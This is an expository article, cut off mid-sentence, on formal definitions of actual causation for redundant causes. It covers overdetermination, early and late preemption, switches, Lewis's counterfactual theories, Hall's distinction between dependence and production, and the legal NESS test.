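# Definitions of actual causation for redundant causes

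## What redundant causes are and how they are modelled

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it caused, such as a dropped cigarette and the loss of a house. Historians and doctors look for it, as do lawyers assigning liability and engineers tracing software faults. The usual test is to ask whether the outcome would still have happened without the event. This test works badly when causes are redundant. A redundant cause is an act that was enough for the outcome, or part of what was enough, when something else would have brought about the outcome without it.

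In the simplest case of redundant causes, two fires start independently and reach a house at the same moment, each large enough to burn it down. The house burns down, but it would have done so even if one of the fires had been absent, so the loss did not depend on either fire alone. Yet it seems odd to conclude that neither fire caused the loss, since nothing else was burning. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed many formal definitions of actual causation, and they disagree most about redundant causes.

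### Actual and general causation

"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a claim about kinds of events, which philosophers call general or type causation. "Smoking caused John's lung cancer" is a claim of actual causation, about one man and one illness. Beckers (2016), in *Actual Causation*, uses these examples to show that the general claim does not settle the particular one. John may have smoked but developed cancer because he spent years in a coal mine. General laws help people predict what will follow before they act, whereas questions of actual causation come up afterwards, when the facts are known.

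Either kind can occur without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives the example of a golfer whose ball strikes a tree, rebounds and drops into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, though hitting trees does not in general cause holes-in-one. Conversely, drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, but nobody has ever done it, so it has caused no particular death.

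More evidence will not resolve the case of the two fires, because two people can agree on when each fire started, how fast it spread and what it would have done alone, and still disagree about what caused the loss. Beckers assumes that the investigator already knows every detail of the case and every relevant general law, and asks what then makes it true that one event caused another.

### Variables, equations and interventions

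Most of the recent definitions share a notation, the structural causal model. This is a set of variables with one equation for each, stating how the other variables fix its value. Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Productive Actual Causation*, model the two fires with three variables. X1 is 1 if the northern fire burns and 0 if it does not, X2 does the same for the southern fire, and Y is 1 if the house burns down. Whatever started the fires lies outside the model, so the model simply takes it as given that X1 = 1 and X2 = 1. The house has the equation

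Y = X1 ∨ X2

where ∨ means "or": Y is 1 if at least one of the fires burns. (The other two signs in this literature are ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not".) Had each fire been too small to destroy the house without the other's help, the equation would have been Y = X1 ∧ X2, and the puzzle would not arise, since putting out either fire would have saved the house.

The equals sign is a little misleading, because the variables on the right affect the one on the left but not the other way round. Putting out the fires changes what happens to the house, but fireproofing the house doesn't affect the fires. Some papers use := to show this.

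An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation, and the rest of the model is then recomputed. Removing the northern fire is usually written do(X1 = 0). Interventions require that one equation can, at least in principle, be disrupted without changing the others, a property called modularity. They give a precise meaning to counterfactuals, statements about what would have happened if something had been otherwise. A counterfactual is evaluated by setting the variable and recomputing the model.

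They also exclude reasoning backwards from an act to what must have preceded it, which ordinary speech allows. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, give the example of someone holding a gun who reasons that if he had fired it a moment ago, nobody would have been standing in front of it, because he is no murderer. An intervention on the trigger does not change who was standing there.

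Removing the northern fire sets X1 to 0. X2 does not depend on X1, so it stays at 1, and the house still burns because Y = 0 ∨ 1 = 1. Removing only the southern fire gives Y = 1 ∨ 0 = 1. Only an intervention that removes both fires makes Y = 0.

One event counterfactually depends on another if it would not have occurred had the other not occurred. Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* uses this definition, which is standard in the literature. Lawyers call this the but-for test. According to Collins and colleagues, counterfactual theories of causation start from this idea, and the best known is David Lewis's 1973 theory. For example, striking a glass caused it to shatter because it would not have shattered if nobody had struck it. Neither of the two fires passes the test individually, but they pass it when taken together.

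This pattern, in which two or more acts that are each sufficient take effect together, is called symmetric overdetermination. Beckers reports that the majority in the literature counts both acts as causes, and adds that one could also write a definition under which neither is. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) discusses harder, related cases, in which factors are neither necessary nor sufficient by themselves. For example, suppose there are three fires, and it would take any two of them to destroy the house. If all three burn, no single fire is necessary or sufficient.

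### Early preemption, and how to read a neuron diagram

In preemption, only one of the routes to the outcome is completed, and the act that starts it also cuts off a backup. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) treats preemption and overdetermination as the two archetypes of the field. The distinction between them is not entirely clear, and Dyrkolbotn remarks that the exact meaning of both terms "tends to remain elusive".

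The Stanford Encyclopedia's example of early preemption concerns two people with a grievance against the same neighbour. One of them announces that he will throw a rock at the neighbour's window. The other therefore stays at home to establish an alibi. The rock hits and the window breaks. Let C stand for the thrower's grievance, D for his throw, A for the other person's grievance, B for the throw she would have made, and E for the breaking of the window. Then:

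D = C
B = A ∧ ¬C
E = B ∨ D

Both people are aggrieved, so A = 1 and C = 1, which gives D = 1, B = 0 and E = 1. If the thrower had not been aggrieved (C = 0), D would have been 0, but B would have been 1 ∧ 1 = 1 and the window would still have broken, so C fails the but-for test. But nearly everyone judges that C was a cause of the breakage and that A, the grievance of the person who stayed at home, was not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens disagree, denying that the preempting event is a cause in such cases.

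Philosophers often draw cases of this kind as neuron diagrams. Each circle is a neuron, shaded if it fires and white otherwise, and time runs from left to right. An arrow from one neuron to another means that if the first fires, it stimulates the second. A line ending in a dot means that if the first fires, it stops the second from firing, even if other neurons stimulate the second. In the diagram for early preemption, A and C are on the left. C has an arrow to D and a dot-ended line to B, A has an arrow to B, and both B and D have arrows to E. Every circle is shaded except B.

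Whether a cause is redundant depends on both the equations and which neurons actually fire, which the shading shows. Beckers compares this diagram with another that has the same connections but in which A does not fire, so there is no backup for C to cut off. Recomputing with A = 0 shows that the last neuron would not have fired without C, so C passes the but-for test.

### Late preemption

In the best-known example in the field, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw was accurate too, and his rock flies through the place where the bottle had been. Lee and Bareinboim use the standard model, in which ST and BT say whether Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH whether their rocks hit, and BS whether the bottle shatters:

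SH = ST
BH = BT ∧ ¬SH
BS = SH ∨ BH

The actual values are ST = BT = SH = BS = 1 and BH = 0. If Suzy had not thrown, SH would have been 0, BH would have been 1, and Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle. So her throw fails the but-for test as well. The usual verdict is that her throw caused the shattering and Billy's did not. Beckers, whom the Encyclopedia describes as a dissenter about preemption, treats this verdict as intuitively evident here.

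The only difference between these equations and those of early preemption is that the hit SH, rather than the grievance C, stops the backup. This matters when one intervenes halfway along the successful route. In the early case, if the aggrieved thrower announces his plan but keeps the rock in his hand at the last moment, setting D = 0 while C stays at 1 gives B = 0 and E = 0. The window survives because the other person is already at home. In the late case, if Suzy throws but her rock swerves, setting SH = 0 gives BH = 1 and BS = 1, so Billy's rock hits the bottle and shatters it. The preemption counts as late because Billy's rock remains a threat until the bottle breaks.

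The variables SH and BH matter because they distinguish Suzy's role from Billy's. The simpler equation BS = ST ∨ BT is true, but it has the same form as the equation for the two fires and treats Suzy and Billy identically. If the rocks had arrived together, the equation for Billy's hit would be BH = BT, and the case would be one of symmetric overdetermination.

In many cases of late preemption, the cause makes the outcome happen sooner. Without Suzy's throw, the bottle would have shattered a moment later, and if that counts as a different shattering, the actual one did depend on her throw. Similarly, the Encyclopedia's Patricia, who has a terminal disease, dies of an accidental morphine overdose sooner than the disease would have killed her. But a cause can also delay the outcome. The Encyclopedia's Quentin has chemotherapy for a cancer that would have killed him in January, the treatment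 weakens his immune system, and he dies of pneumonia in February. The chemotherapy delayed his death and still seems to be a cause of it. If the dates are adjusted so that he would have died at exactly the same time without the treatment, the timing of his death does not depend on the treatment at all.

The reply does show that redundancy depends on how finely one describes the outcome. In an example from Lee and Bareinboim, Alice and Bob each send a file to a server. If the server locks after the first write, it stores Alice's version, which depends on Alice and not on Bob. If it merges the two, the stored file contains both contributions and depends on each. But if the outcome is only whether the server holds any file, both settings give the two-fires equation, and neither request passes the but-for test.

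Describing outcomes as finely as possible does not solve the problem in general, because anything that altered any detail of the shattering would then count among its causes. Lee and Bareinboim instead let the question determine how finely the outcome is described. Someone who asks why the bottle shattered normally wants to know why it shattered rather than stayed whole, and is not interested in the pattern of the fragments.

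### Switches

A switch is an event that only selects which of two routes leads to an outcome that happens either way. Imagine a lamp with a bulb on the left and a bulb on the right. Filipa flips a switch to the right, Phoebe turns on the power, the right bulb lights and the room is bright. With S for the position of the switch (1 for right), C1 and C2 for the right and left bulbs, Y for the brightness of the room, and the power taken as given:

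C1 = S
C2 = ¬S
Y = C1 ∨ C2

In the actual case, S = 1, C1 = 1, C2 = 0 and Y = 1. Had Filipa left the switch alone, the left bulb would have lit instead and the room would have been just as bright. Her flip therefore fails the but-for test, and this time most authors think the test gives the right answer. Phoebe's turning on the power was a cause of the room being bright, whereas Filipa's flip only affected which bulb lit it.

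If the left bulb had been broken, the room would have stayed dark without the flip, and Filipa's act would now look like a cause along with Phoebe's. Yet nothing along the route the current actually took would be different. To tell whether the flip was a cause, one therefore has to know something about the route not taken as well as the chain from the flip to the light.

Switches are also hard to tell apart from early preemption. If we take A = 1 as given in the example of the two aggrieved people, the equations become D = C, B = ¬C and E = B ∨ D, which are the lamp's equations with different letters. Lee and Bareinboim observe that early preemption, modelled this coarsely, has the structure of a switch. Yet the usual verdict is that the grievance is a cause and the flip is not. Keeping both verdicts requires a more detailed model. Lee and Bareinboim suggest an outcome variable that records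 whose throw did the damage, which would give the result a but-for dependence on the thrower.

### Default and deviant values

Hall (2007), in *Structural Equations and Causation*, argues that standard approaches using structural equations face deep problems, the most interesting of which is that they do not distinguish a system's default states from deviations. A variable's default value is the one it has when nothing acts on it, and a deviant value is any value it takes when something does. For a neuron, not firing is the default and firing is deviant.

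The argument rests on pairs of cases that have the same equations and values but different verdicts. In one version, a boulder comes loose and rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, jumps aside and survives. Let C = 1 mean that the boulder comes loose, A = 1 that nothing else endangers her, B = 1 that she is in no danger at all, D = 1 that she jumps, and E = 1 that she survives. Then D = C, B = A ∧ ¬C and E = B ∨ D, with A, C, D and E at 1 and B at 0. These are the same equations and values as in the model of the broken window. But hardly anyone would say that the boulder caused the hiker to survive. It created a danger and also triggered the jump that removed the danger, so it had no net effect on her survival.

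The two cases have different defaults. In the window case, E = 1 is deviant because windows stay whole if left alone, and B = 0 is a default because it means a throw never took place. In the hiker case, E = 1 is the default because people generally go on living if nothing happens to them, and B = 0 is deviant because it means a threat has arrived. The candidate cause is equally deviant in both cases, so the difference has to come from the other variables.

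Some authors therefore include the defaults in the model. *Causation, Production, and Dependence* gives a causal model five parts: the variables whose values come from outside, those values, the remaining variables, their equations, and a list of which values are default. A neuron diagram shows the defaults without a list, since an unshaded circle always represents a neuron at rest. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer, among others, have criticized the proposal. It is also easier to apply to neurons than to people, because it is not obvious what a person does when nothing acts on them.

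### Which facts to hold fixed

Evaluating any counterfactual requires keeping some facts fixed and letting others change. A match would light if struck, but it does not follow that it would light if struck in a room without oxygen. Collins and colleagues conclude that no single set of background truths works for every supposition. In the but-for test, we remove the act, keep everything that does not depend on it, and let the rest change according to the equations. The definitions in the literature modify this procedure in different ways.

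For the two fires, removing X1 makes a difference only if one also changes X2 to 0, which means imagining away a fire that really burned. Suzy's case allows a less drastic change. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so one can hold BH at 0 while removing Suzy's throw. Then BS = 0 ∨ 0 = 0, and her throw makes a difference. A more drastic option is to remove Billy's throw altogether, returning BT to its default, and examine what remains. Each of these changes needs some justification, because if any surrounding fact could be fixed or changed at will, almost anything would count as a cause. The problem already arises with the lamp. The left bulb was off, and if one holds C2 at 0 and flips the switch back, the room goes dark. The method that made Suzy's throw a cause therefore makes Filipa's flip one too. An author who wants the usual verdict on both cases needs a rule about which facts may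 be kept, changed or removed that counts the throw as a cause but not the flip.

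## Dependence as the test of causation

The simplest definition of causation is the but-for test itself: C caused E if and only if both happened and E would not have happened without C. Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, adds that C and E must be wholly distinct events. In an example from Coady's *Preemption and the Counterfactual Analysis of Causation* (1999), the Battle of the Somme would not have taken place without the First World War, but the war did not cause the battle, because the battle was part of the war. Coady knew of no other contemporary author prepared to defend the definition as it stands.

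In a structural causal model, the equations determine what stays the same when one removes C. Philosophers who want to explain causation through counterfactuals need another way to determine this. Collins and colleagues point out that these philosophers cannot simply keep whatever C did not cause, because that assumes the notion they are trying to define. David Lewis proposed imagining a history that matches the actual one until shortly before C, when a small violation of the laws of nature prevents C. After that, events follow the laws again. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis adds that we imagine C gone completely, with nothing similar in its place. For example, to suppose that Suzy did not throw is to suppose that she threw nothing, not that she threw slightly less hard.

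The definition is meant to capture all the causes of an event, including those nobody would bother to mention. If lightning causes a forest fire, for example, the oxygen in the air and the dry wood are causes too. Hall calls this the egalitarian sense of "cause" and complains that critics of the definition do not always keep to it.

### Advantages of the definition

Dependence identifies what someone could have done to avoid the outcome. If the loss of a house depended on a dropped cigarette, putting out the cigarette would have saved the house. A fire brigade that could reach only the northern fire would not have saved it if the loss did not depend on that fire.

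The definition also applies to omissions as it does to acts. Suppose a watchman sees smoke but does not ring the alarm, and the house would have survived if he had. Then his failure to ring it was a cause of the loss, just as the cigarette was. So was the same failure by every neighbour who could have rung the alarm. This seems wrong as a list of people to blame, but less strange as a list of all the causes. Lewis regards absences as a problem for every theory, including his own, because something that does not exist cannot stand in a relation to anything. Still, we can easily ask what would have happened if the watchman had rung the alarm.

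The definition also doesn't require any account of how causes are physically connected to their effects. Lewis notes that a low-carbohydrate dinner causes low blood sugar by a quite different mechanism from the one by which one billiard ball moves another, and he wants to know what all such mechanisms have in common. Sometimes there is hardly any mechanism, as in an example he takes from Michael McDermott. An assistant stops a crazed American president from launching a nuclear attack on Russia, which would have led to a counterstrike that prevented a man named Joe Blow from eating breakfast the next day. The breakfast depends on the assistant's action, although little happens between the two events.

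When Lewis began, the main rival view was that a cause belongs to a set of conditions that together guarantee the effect, given the laws of nature. But a falling barometer can belong to such a set for a storm without causing the storm. The view also gives the wrong result in cases of preemption. Given the laws of nature and the bottle being in place, Billy's throw was enough for a shattering, so the view counts it as a cause along with Suzy's.

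### Chains of dependence

Under the simple definition, Filipa's flip of the switch is not a cause, which is the usual verdict, but neither are the two fires, the thrower's grievance or Suzy's throw. Lewis considers some of these last results more serious than others. He finds it unclear what to say about each of two symmetrical causes, so he sets such cases aside as poor tests of a theory. In preemption, he thinks one candidate was clearly a cause and the other clearly was not, and that a theory has to imply this.

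His 1973 theory keeps dependence but allows it to work in steps. C is a cause of E if there is a chain of actual events from C to E, each of which depends on the one before. In the example of the two aggrieved people, the chain has two links:

1. The throw depended on the grievance.
2. The breaking of the window depended on the throw, because by then the other person was already at home.

The window's breaking did not depend directly on the grievance, but the chain makes the grievance a cause. No such chain starts from the other person's grievance, because she never threw anything.

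The second link holds only under the ban on reasoning backwards from an event to its causes. Without the ban, someone could argue that if the man had not thrown, it would have been because he had no grievance, and then the other person would have thrown instead.

Chains of dependence do not help with late preemption. Suzy's hit depended on her throw, but the shattering did not depend on her hit. Adding more steps makes no difference, because if her rock had vanished a centimetre from the glass, Billy's would still have shattered it. The method also fails for the two fires, for a similar reason. One could add the northern fire's arrival at the north wall as a step, but the house would have burned down without it, because the southern fire was at the other wall.

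Counting chains of dependence as causation also undoes the simple definition's success with switches. The lighting of the right bulb depended on Filipa's flip. The brightness of the room depended on the right bulb, because setting C1 = 0 while S stays at 1 leaves the left bulb off and the room dark. The flip is therefore linked to the brightness by a chain and counts as a cause of it. The boulder likewise counts as a cause of the hiker's survival, since her case has the same equations as the broken window. In another example, which Coady borrows from Hartry Field, an enemy lights the fuse of a bomb in your apartment, a friend stamps it out, and you go on breathing. The stamping depended on the lighting and your breathing depended on the stamping, but it is hard to believe that your enemy caused you to go on breathing. Coady concludes that causation does not always pass along a chain, and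 that the simple definition gets these cases right. Lewis accepts that causation passes along the chain and tries to explain away the intuition that it doesn't.

For a time Lewis had another answer to late preemption, quasi-dependence. If Billy had been absent, and Suzy's throw, the flight of her rock and the shattering had been exactly as they were, the shattering would have depended on the throw. Lewis reasoned that a process with the same internal character, under the same laws, must be equally causal whether or not Billy is nearby. He later called this "a bad idea" and gave five reasons, one of which is a kind of preemption in which nothing interrupts the backup. A sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" to soldiers who always obey the senior officer. The soldiers advance because of the major, but the sergeant's order reaches them just as it would if he had been alone, so by the same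 reasoning his order would also be a cause.

### Finely individuated events

Another response is to count a slightly later shattering as a different event, so the actual shattering did depend on Suzy's throw. Philosophers call an event "fragile" if a small change in its time or manner would have made it a different event.

Lewis objected that treating events as fragile, so that a death at a different time or in a different manner is a different death, produces far too many causes. Poison works more slowly on a full stomach, so a poisoned man's dinner affects when and how he dies, and if his death is fragile, the dinner is one of its causes. In Lewis's best-known objection, a doctor keeps a patient alive until 4:12, when the patient would otherwise have died at 4:08. If the time is essential to the death, the death at 4:12 would not have happened without the doctor, so the doctor caused it.

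Hall replies that the four minutes are irrelevant. If the doctor keeps the patient alive until June 2004 instead of June 2003, saying that the doctor caused the death sounds just as bad, yet it would be ridiculous to insist that a death a year later is the same death. Making events less fragile therefore does not remove the problem.

Hall also doubts that the result is false. He discusses an example of Jonathan Bennett's, in which heavy rain in April saves a forest that would otherwise have burned in May, and lightning sets fire to it in June. Hall argues that the rain was a cause of the June fire, because one cause of the fire was that there was still a forest to burn, and one cause of that was the rain. The same reasoning applies to the doctor, since a patient has to be alive at 4:12 to die then. Hall thinks this conclusion about the rain sounds absurd because we hear it as a claim about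 what rain generally does, or about the most important cause. But his argument assumes that causation passes along a chain, so someone who denies that Field's enemy is a cause of breathing can reject it too. Hall eventually concludes that the rain is a cause in the sense of dependence but not in the sense of production.

In *Making a Contribution and Making a Difference*, McDonnell makes a related complaint about the objection from too many causes. If a dog barks in the distance as Suzy's rock hits a window, the sound slightly alters how the glass breaks. Most philosophers refuse to count the bark as a cause, but McDonnell points out that it did contribute something, and that Lewis set out to find all the causes, however unimportant. Anyone who excludes the bark as irrelevant is asking a narrower question, about what made a particular difference that interests us.

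Treating events as fragile would also make each of the two fires a cause, since the house would have burned down slightly differently with only one. But the fires would then count as causes for the same reason the dog's bark does, and this doesn't settle whether either fire caused the house to burn down rather than survive.

### Coady's defence of the simple definition

Coady distinguishes finely between events without making every event fragile. He argues that preemption, as Lewis defines it, does not exist, because people who describe such cases use one name for several events.

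The argument starts from Alvin Goldman's example of John, who is tense after a quarrel, answers the telephone and says "Hello" much too loudly. His tension caused him to say it loudly but did not cause him to say it. Coady follows Lewis in concluding that two events took place at once, one that would still have occurred if John had spoken softly and one that would not. "John's saying hello" can refer to either. Similarly, "Fred's house" may or may not include the garage, and usually nobody needs to decide.

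The question "Did Suzy's throw cause the shattering?" therefore has no single answer. Her throw caused the bottle to shatter when it did, so in the precise sense this is ordinary causation. But Billy's rock was on its way and would have shattered the bottle anyway, so in the loose sense this is symmetric overdetermination, in which neither throw is separately a cause. Coady adds that ordinary standards fall between these extremes, which is why people name Suzy and not Billy as the cause.

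This position is consistent, but it has drawbacks. Lee and Bareinboim take the normal question to be why the bottle shattered rather than stayed whole, and on this position the answer to that question is that Suzy was not a cause. McDonnell warns that with so many events to choose from, almost any causal claim will be true of one of them, including the claim about the dog.

Early preemption is harder still, because the outcome need not come any later without the cause. In Coady's example, Charley and Cecil each decide to kill Edgar, and Cecil gives up when he sees Charley on his way. Without Charley's decision, Edgar's death would have involved a different bullet, but his funeral might have been exactly the same. Coady accepts that in such a case Charley's decision may not have caused the funeral, and suggests that we are reluctant to agree because exact duplicates are rare.

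More recently, Northcott (2021) defended the simple theory in *Pre-emption cases may support, not undermine, the counterfactual theory of causation*. He understands the theory contrastively, as a claim about one alternative rather than another, and argues that intuition goes firmly against it in only some cases of preemption.

### Causation as influence

Lewis's last theory, published in 2000 and expanded in 2004, grew out of a suggestion by L. A. Paul, who revised the test for dependence rather than treating events as fragile. Under the revised test, E depends on C if, without C, E would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later than it did. Suzy's throw then counts as a cause of the shattering and Billy's does not, whether or not a later shattering would have been the same event. But anything that makes an event happen earlier also counts as a cause. In Penelope Mackie's example,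 someone who plans to visit Paris in September is summoned to court that month and goes in August instead. It would be odd to say that the summons caused the visit.

Paul's version also excludes causes that delay their effects. Lewis wanted to include them, along with causes that affect only how something happens. He then considered different versions of the cause as well as the effect. Instead of only removing C, one considers a range of slightly different versions of it, C1, C2 and so on, and asks which version of E would have followed each. C influences E if there is a substantial range of such versions and at least some would have led to different versions of E. C causes E if a chain of influence runs from C to E. Lewis compares this to finding out how a machine works by wiggling one part at a time and seeing what else wiggles.

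If Suzy had thrown a little earlier, or with a heavier rock, the bottle would have shattered earlier or into different pieces. Similar changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. The definition also distinguishes between the two officers. If the major had shouted "Retreat!", the soldiers would have retreated, but a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing.

The word "almost" is needed because Billy's rock exerts a tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's. Lewis replies that her throw still makes much more difference than his, and that people speak as if a large difference of degree were all or nothing. If Billy's throw made about as much difference as Suzy's, Lewis would call it a joint cause. Whether something is a cause now depends on how much influence is enough, and Lewis does not give a threshold. The change also makes it harder to exclude Filipa's flip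 of the switch as a cause, since it determined which side of the room the light came from.

Influence counts each of the two fires as a cause, because a larger or earlier northern fire would have changed how the house burned. But the test now concerns how the house burned, not whether it would have been lost. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, describe the counterfactual approach as having moved step by step away from its core idea in response to counterexamples, and influence is a clear example. *The metaphysics of causal models* criticizes Lewis's theory for handling Billy and Suzy by closely tracking the symptoms of causation. A cause usually leaves its own marks on the effect, but those marks don't make it a cause.

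### The two fires as a group

We can keep the simple definition and still avoid the conclusion that nothing burned down the house. Lewis remarks that even if neither of two symmetrical causes counts individually, we can still call their combination a cause. The two fires together do pass the but-for test. McDonnell gives the example of a firing squad of eight who each fire a fatal shot, where the prisoner's death depends on the squad as a whole but not on any one member.

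The reply explains why it would be wrong to say that the loss had no cause. It works less well for the two fires than for the squad, because a squad acts together, while the fires started independently and have little in common except the house. Coady allows that the combination may be a cause, but only if the combination is itself an event. The verdict also depends on how we describe the outcome. As McDonnell notes, nothing makes the difference between a mortal dying and never dying, so even the squad passes the test only if we consider only certain deaths.

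A larger difficulty is that dependence on a group does not show which of its members are causes. The house would also have survived without the group made up of the two fires and a passing cyclist, even though the cyclist did not help destroy it. Allowing only groups from which no member can be dropped excludes the cyclist, and the Halpern–Pearl definitions include a version of this condition. But it still does not distinguish a cause from a backup. The bottle would have survived if neither Suzy nor Billy had thrown, and removing only one throw would not have saved it. Their throws therefore form the same kind of group as the two fires, although Billy's rock never touched the bottle. The two aggrieved people also form such a group, although one of them stayed at home.

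## Production as the test of causation

The but-for test does not use the fact that Suzy's rock struck the bottle and Billy's did not. Hall uses this difference as the basis for a second kind of causation, which he calls production. One event produces another if it brings about the other through a connected chain of events, whether or not there was a backup. Hall treats production separately because, he argues, several plausible claims about causes cannot all be true of a single relation.

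### Five theses and a conflict

Hall considers five theses about causation:

- Transitivity: causation passes along chains, so whatever causes one of E's causes also causes E.
- Locality: an unbroken series of intermediate causes, with no gaps in space or time, connects a cause to its effect.
- Intrinsicness: the internal character of a process, together with the laws of nature, settles which of its events are causes. What happens elsewhere is irrelevant.
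- Dependence: if E would not have happened without C, and they are distinct events, then C is a cause of E.
- Omissions: the failure of something to happen can be a cause or an effect.

Counterfactual theories begin with dependence, but their defenders have needed the other ideas to deal with backup causes. Lewis's chains of dependence rely on transitivity, and his quasi-dependence relied on intrinsicness. Locality also distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's, since an unbroken series of events connects her throw, but not his, to the shattering.

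Hall doubts that the time and manner of the shattering could identify its cause instead. In an example he credits to Stephen Yablo, Billy throws a "Smart Rock" with sensors, a computer and an engine. If Suzy's rock had strayed at all, the Smart Rock would have intervened and shattered the bottle in exactly the same way at exactly the same moment. Her throw is perfect, so the Smart Rock doesn't intervene. She still shatters the bottle, although no change to her throw would have made any difference to the shattering. The example is also a problem for Lewis's theory of influence.

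The theses conflict in cases of double prevention, where one event prevents a second that would have prevented the outcome. In one example, Suzy is flying a bomber towards a target with Billy as her escort. Hundreds of miles from her, Billy shoots down an enemy pilot who would otherwise have shot her down. She knows nothing about it and bombs the target. The bombing would not have happened without Billy's shot, so according to the dependence thesis his shot was a cause of it.

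This conflicts with locality, because nothing travelled from Billy's fight to Suzy's plane. One could try to fill the gap with omissions, such as the enemy's failure to approach Suzy and his failure to fire. Hall replies that even if omissions have locations, these would lie where the enemy would have flown. Those locations need not meet Suzy's actual path if she would have swerved to escape him.

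Intrinsicness also fails. Suppose the enemy pilot was waiting for radio instructions, and his base would have told him to attack the nearest target. If the base would instead have called him home, he was no threat and the bombing did not depend on Billy's shot, even though the shot, the explosion and Suzy's flight could be exactly the same. Keeping intrinsicness would require including the base's unsent orders among the causes of the bombing, which Hall calls ridiculous.

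The conflict with transitivity is the most striking. An alarm clock woke the enemy pilot that morning. Without it, he would have missed his patrol and Billy would not have fired. The shot depended on the alarm and the bombing depended on the shot, so by transitivity the alarm was a cause of the bombing. Yet the alarm only led to a danger to Suzy that Billy then removed.

Hall finds the same conflicts when he replaces dependence with omissions. If omissions can ever be causes, the absence of an enemy attack was a cause of the bombing, but no series of events connects the two. Whether the absence mattered also depends on facts outside Suzy's flight. To show the conflict with transitivity, he changes the story so that the enemy had no plans to attack Suzy until Billy fired. The base then ordered any available fighter to go after her, but Billy had shot down the only pilot in the area. Billy's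 shot caused the pilot's absence, and the absence was a cause of the bombing, so by transitivity the shot was a cause of the bombing, even though it only provoked a threat and removed it.

Hall keeps all five theses by assigning them to different concepts. The theses about dependence and omissions hold for causation as dependence, while those about transitivity, locality and intrinsicness hold for causation as production. Billy's shot at the enemy is a case of dependence without production, and Suzy's throw at the bottle is the reverse. Hall admits that his argument does not prove the theses must divide exactly this way, and he offers the division as a working hypothesis.

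### Hall's definition

For Hall, dependence is simply the but-for test, but production takes more work to define. He assumes that the laws of nature are deterministic and that causes neither skip over intervals of time nor act backwards. The definition then has four steps:

1. A set of events at one time is sufficient for a later event E if E would still have followed had those events, and no others, occurred at that time. It is minimally sufficient if no smaller set taken from it is also sufficient.
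2. E has a pure causal history back to some time if, at every moment from then until E, there is exactly one minimally sufficient set for E, and these sets fit together. They fit together if tracing the members of any later set back to an earlier moment leads to all the members of the earlier set and to nothing else.
3. C is a proximate cause of E if both belong to a structure of events that matches, in its internal character, some pure causal history possible under the same laws.
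4. C produces E if a chain of proximate causes leads from C to E.

Without the requirement that the sets fit together, the definition could miss an event that helps to produce an intermediate step, and could include an event that has no intermediate step through which to act.

The case of the two fires has no pure causal history, because each fire is minimally sufficient for the loss of the house, so there are two minimally sufficient sets. But if only the northern fire had burned, that fire, its spread and the loss of the house would have formed a pure causal history. The actual northern fire and its spread match that history, so the northern fire is a producer. The same reasoning applies to the southern fire.

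Suzy's throw qualifies in the same way, since her rock did what it would have done if Billy had been absent. Billy's throw does not qualify, because if he had thrown alone, his rock would have struck the glass, and nothing that actually happened matches that. Backups can therefore make a causal history impure, but the real producer can still match a pure one.

The match cannot be perfect, because a backup usually has some slight effect on the real process. Hall does not say here how close the match must be. Lewis's objection to quasi-dependence also seems to apply, since the definition appears to make the sergeant's order a cause along with the major's. Hall calls his definition speculative and is much more confident of the distinction it is meant to support.

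On Beckers's simpler reading of neuron diagrams, C produces E if a directed path of firing neurons leads from C to E. He also proves that a version of production written in CP-logic, a language for probabilistic causal laws, agrees with Hall's definition on these diagrams. In the diagram for the broken window, C, D and E all fire, so the thrower's grievance produced the breakage. The other person's grievance did not, because its only path to the breakage goes through B, which did not fire. In double prevention, Billy's shot did not produce the bombing, because the path between them goes through the enemy's attack, which never took place.

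### The NESS test

Legal scholars developed a related test. According to *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020), the test goes back to H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's 1959 book *Causation in the Law*, which also influenced the philosopher J. L. Mackie.

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) discusses a house fire that experts blame on a short circuit. The short circuit wasn't necessary for a fire, because an overturned oil stove could have started one. It wasn't sufficient either, because the fire also needed flammable material nearby and the absence of a sprinkler. The short circuit and these other conditions were sufficient together, but the other conditions would not have been sufficient without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

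Mackie thinks that when we say a short circuit caused a fire, we often also imply that no other sufficient set of conditions was present. If lightning strikes a barn just as a tramp drops a lit cigarette in the straw, the fire is symmetrically overdetermined, and neither event meets his requirements for a cause. He considers this a good result, because people hesitate to say that either one caused the fire. He adds that we are free to adopt a rule that makes each a cause.

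Under the NESS test, which the legal scholar Richard Wright put forward in 1985, a cause is a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, even if another sufficient set was present. "Necessary" here means only that the set would not have been sufficient without the cause, so the outcome might have happened anyway. *Causation and the Law* (Fumerton and Kress, 2001) describes Wright's analysis of causation as the most successful and influential recent work in the area, particularly for tort law, which deals with compensation for harm.

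Fumerton and Kress also argue that the test presupposes determinism and cannot explain every case of preemption. For example, Billy's throw seems to belong to a sufficient set too, a problem the main rival to Lewis's 1973 theory already faced. The obvious repair is to require that the set be causally sufficient, but they warn that this risks explaining causation in terms of itself.

Beckers bases his formal version on Wright (2011), *The NESS Account of Natural Causation*, a reply to critics. Wright counts a set of conditions as causally sufficient if it contains everything in the "if" part of a causal law whose "then" part is the outcome. These laws run in one direction and describe a single step, so a longer process needs a chain of them. Beckers treats structural equations as combinations of these laws. This helps someone who knows the causal mechanisms and wants to know which act caused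 the harm, but it does not answer the charge of circularity for anyone who wants to define causation in non-causal terms, because the equations already describe causal mechanisms.

In the formal version, a set of facts is sufficient for E = e if the equation for E gives the value e whatever values the variables outside the set take. Then C = c directly NESS-causes E = e if C = c actually holds and there is a set W of other actual facts such that:

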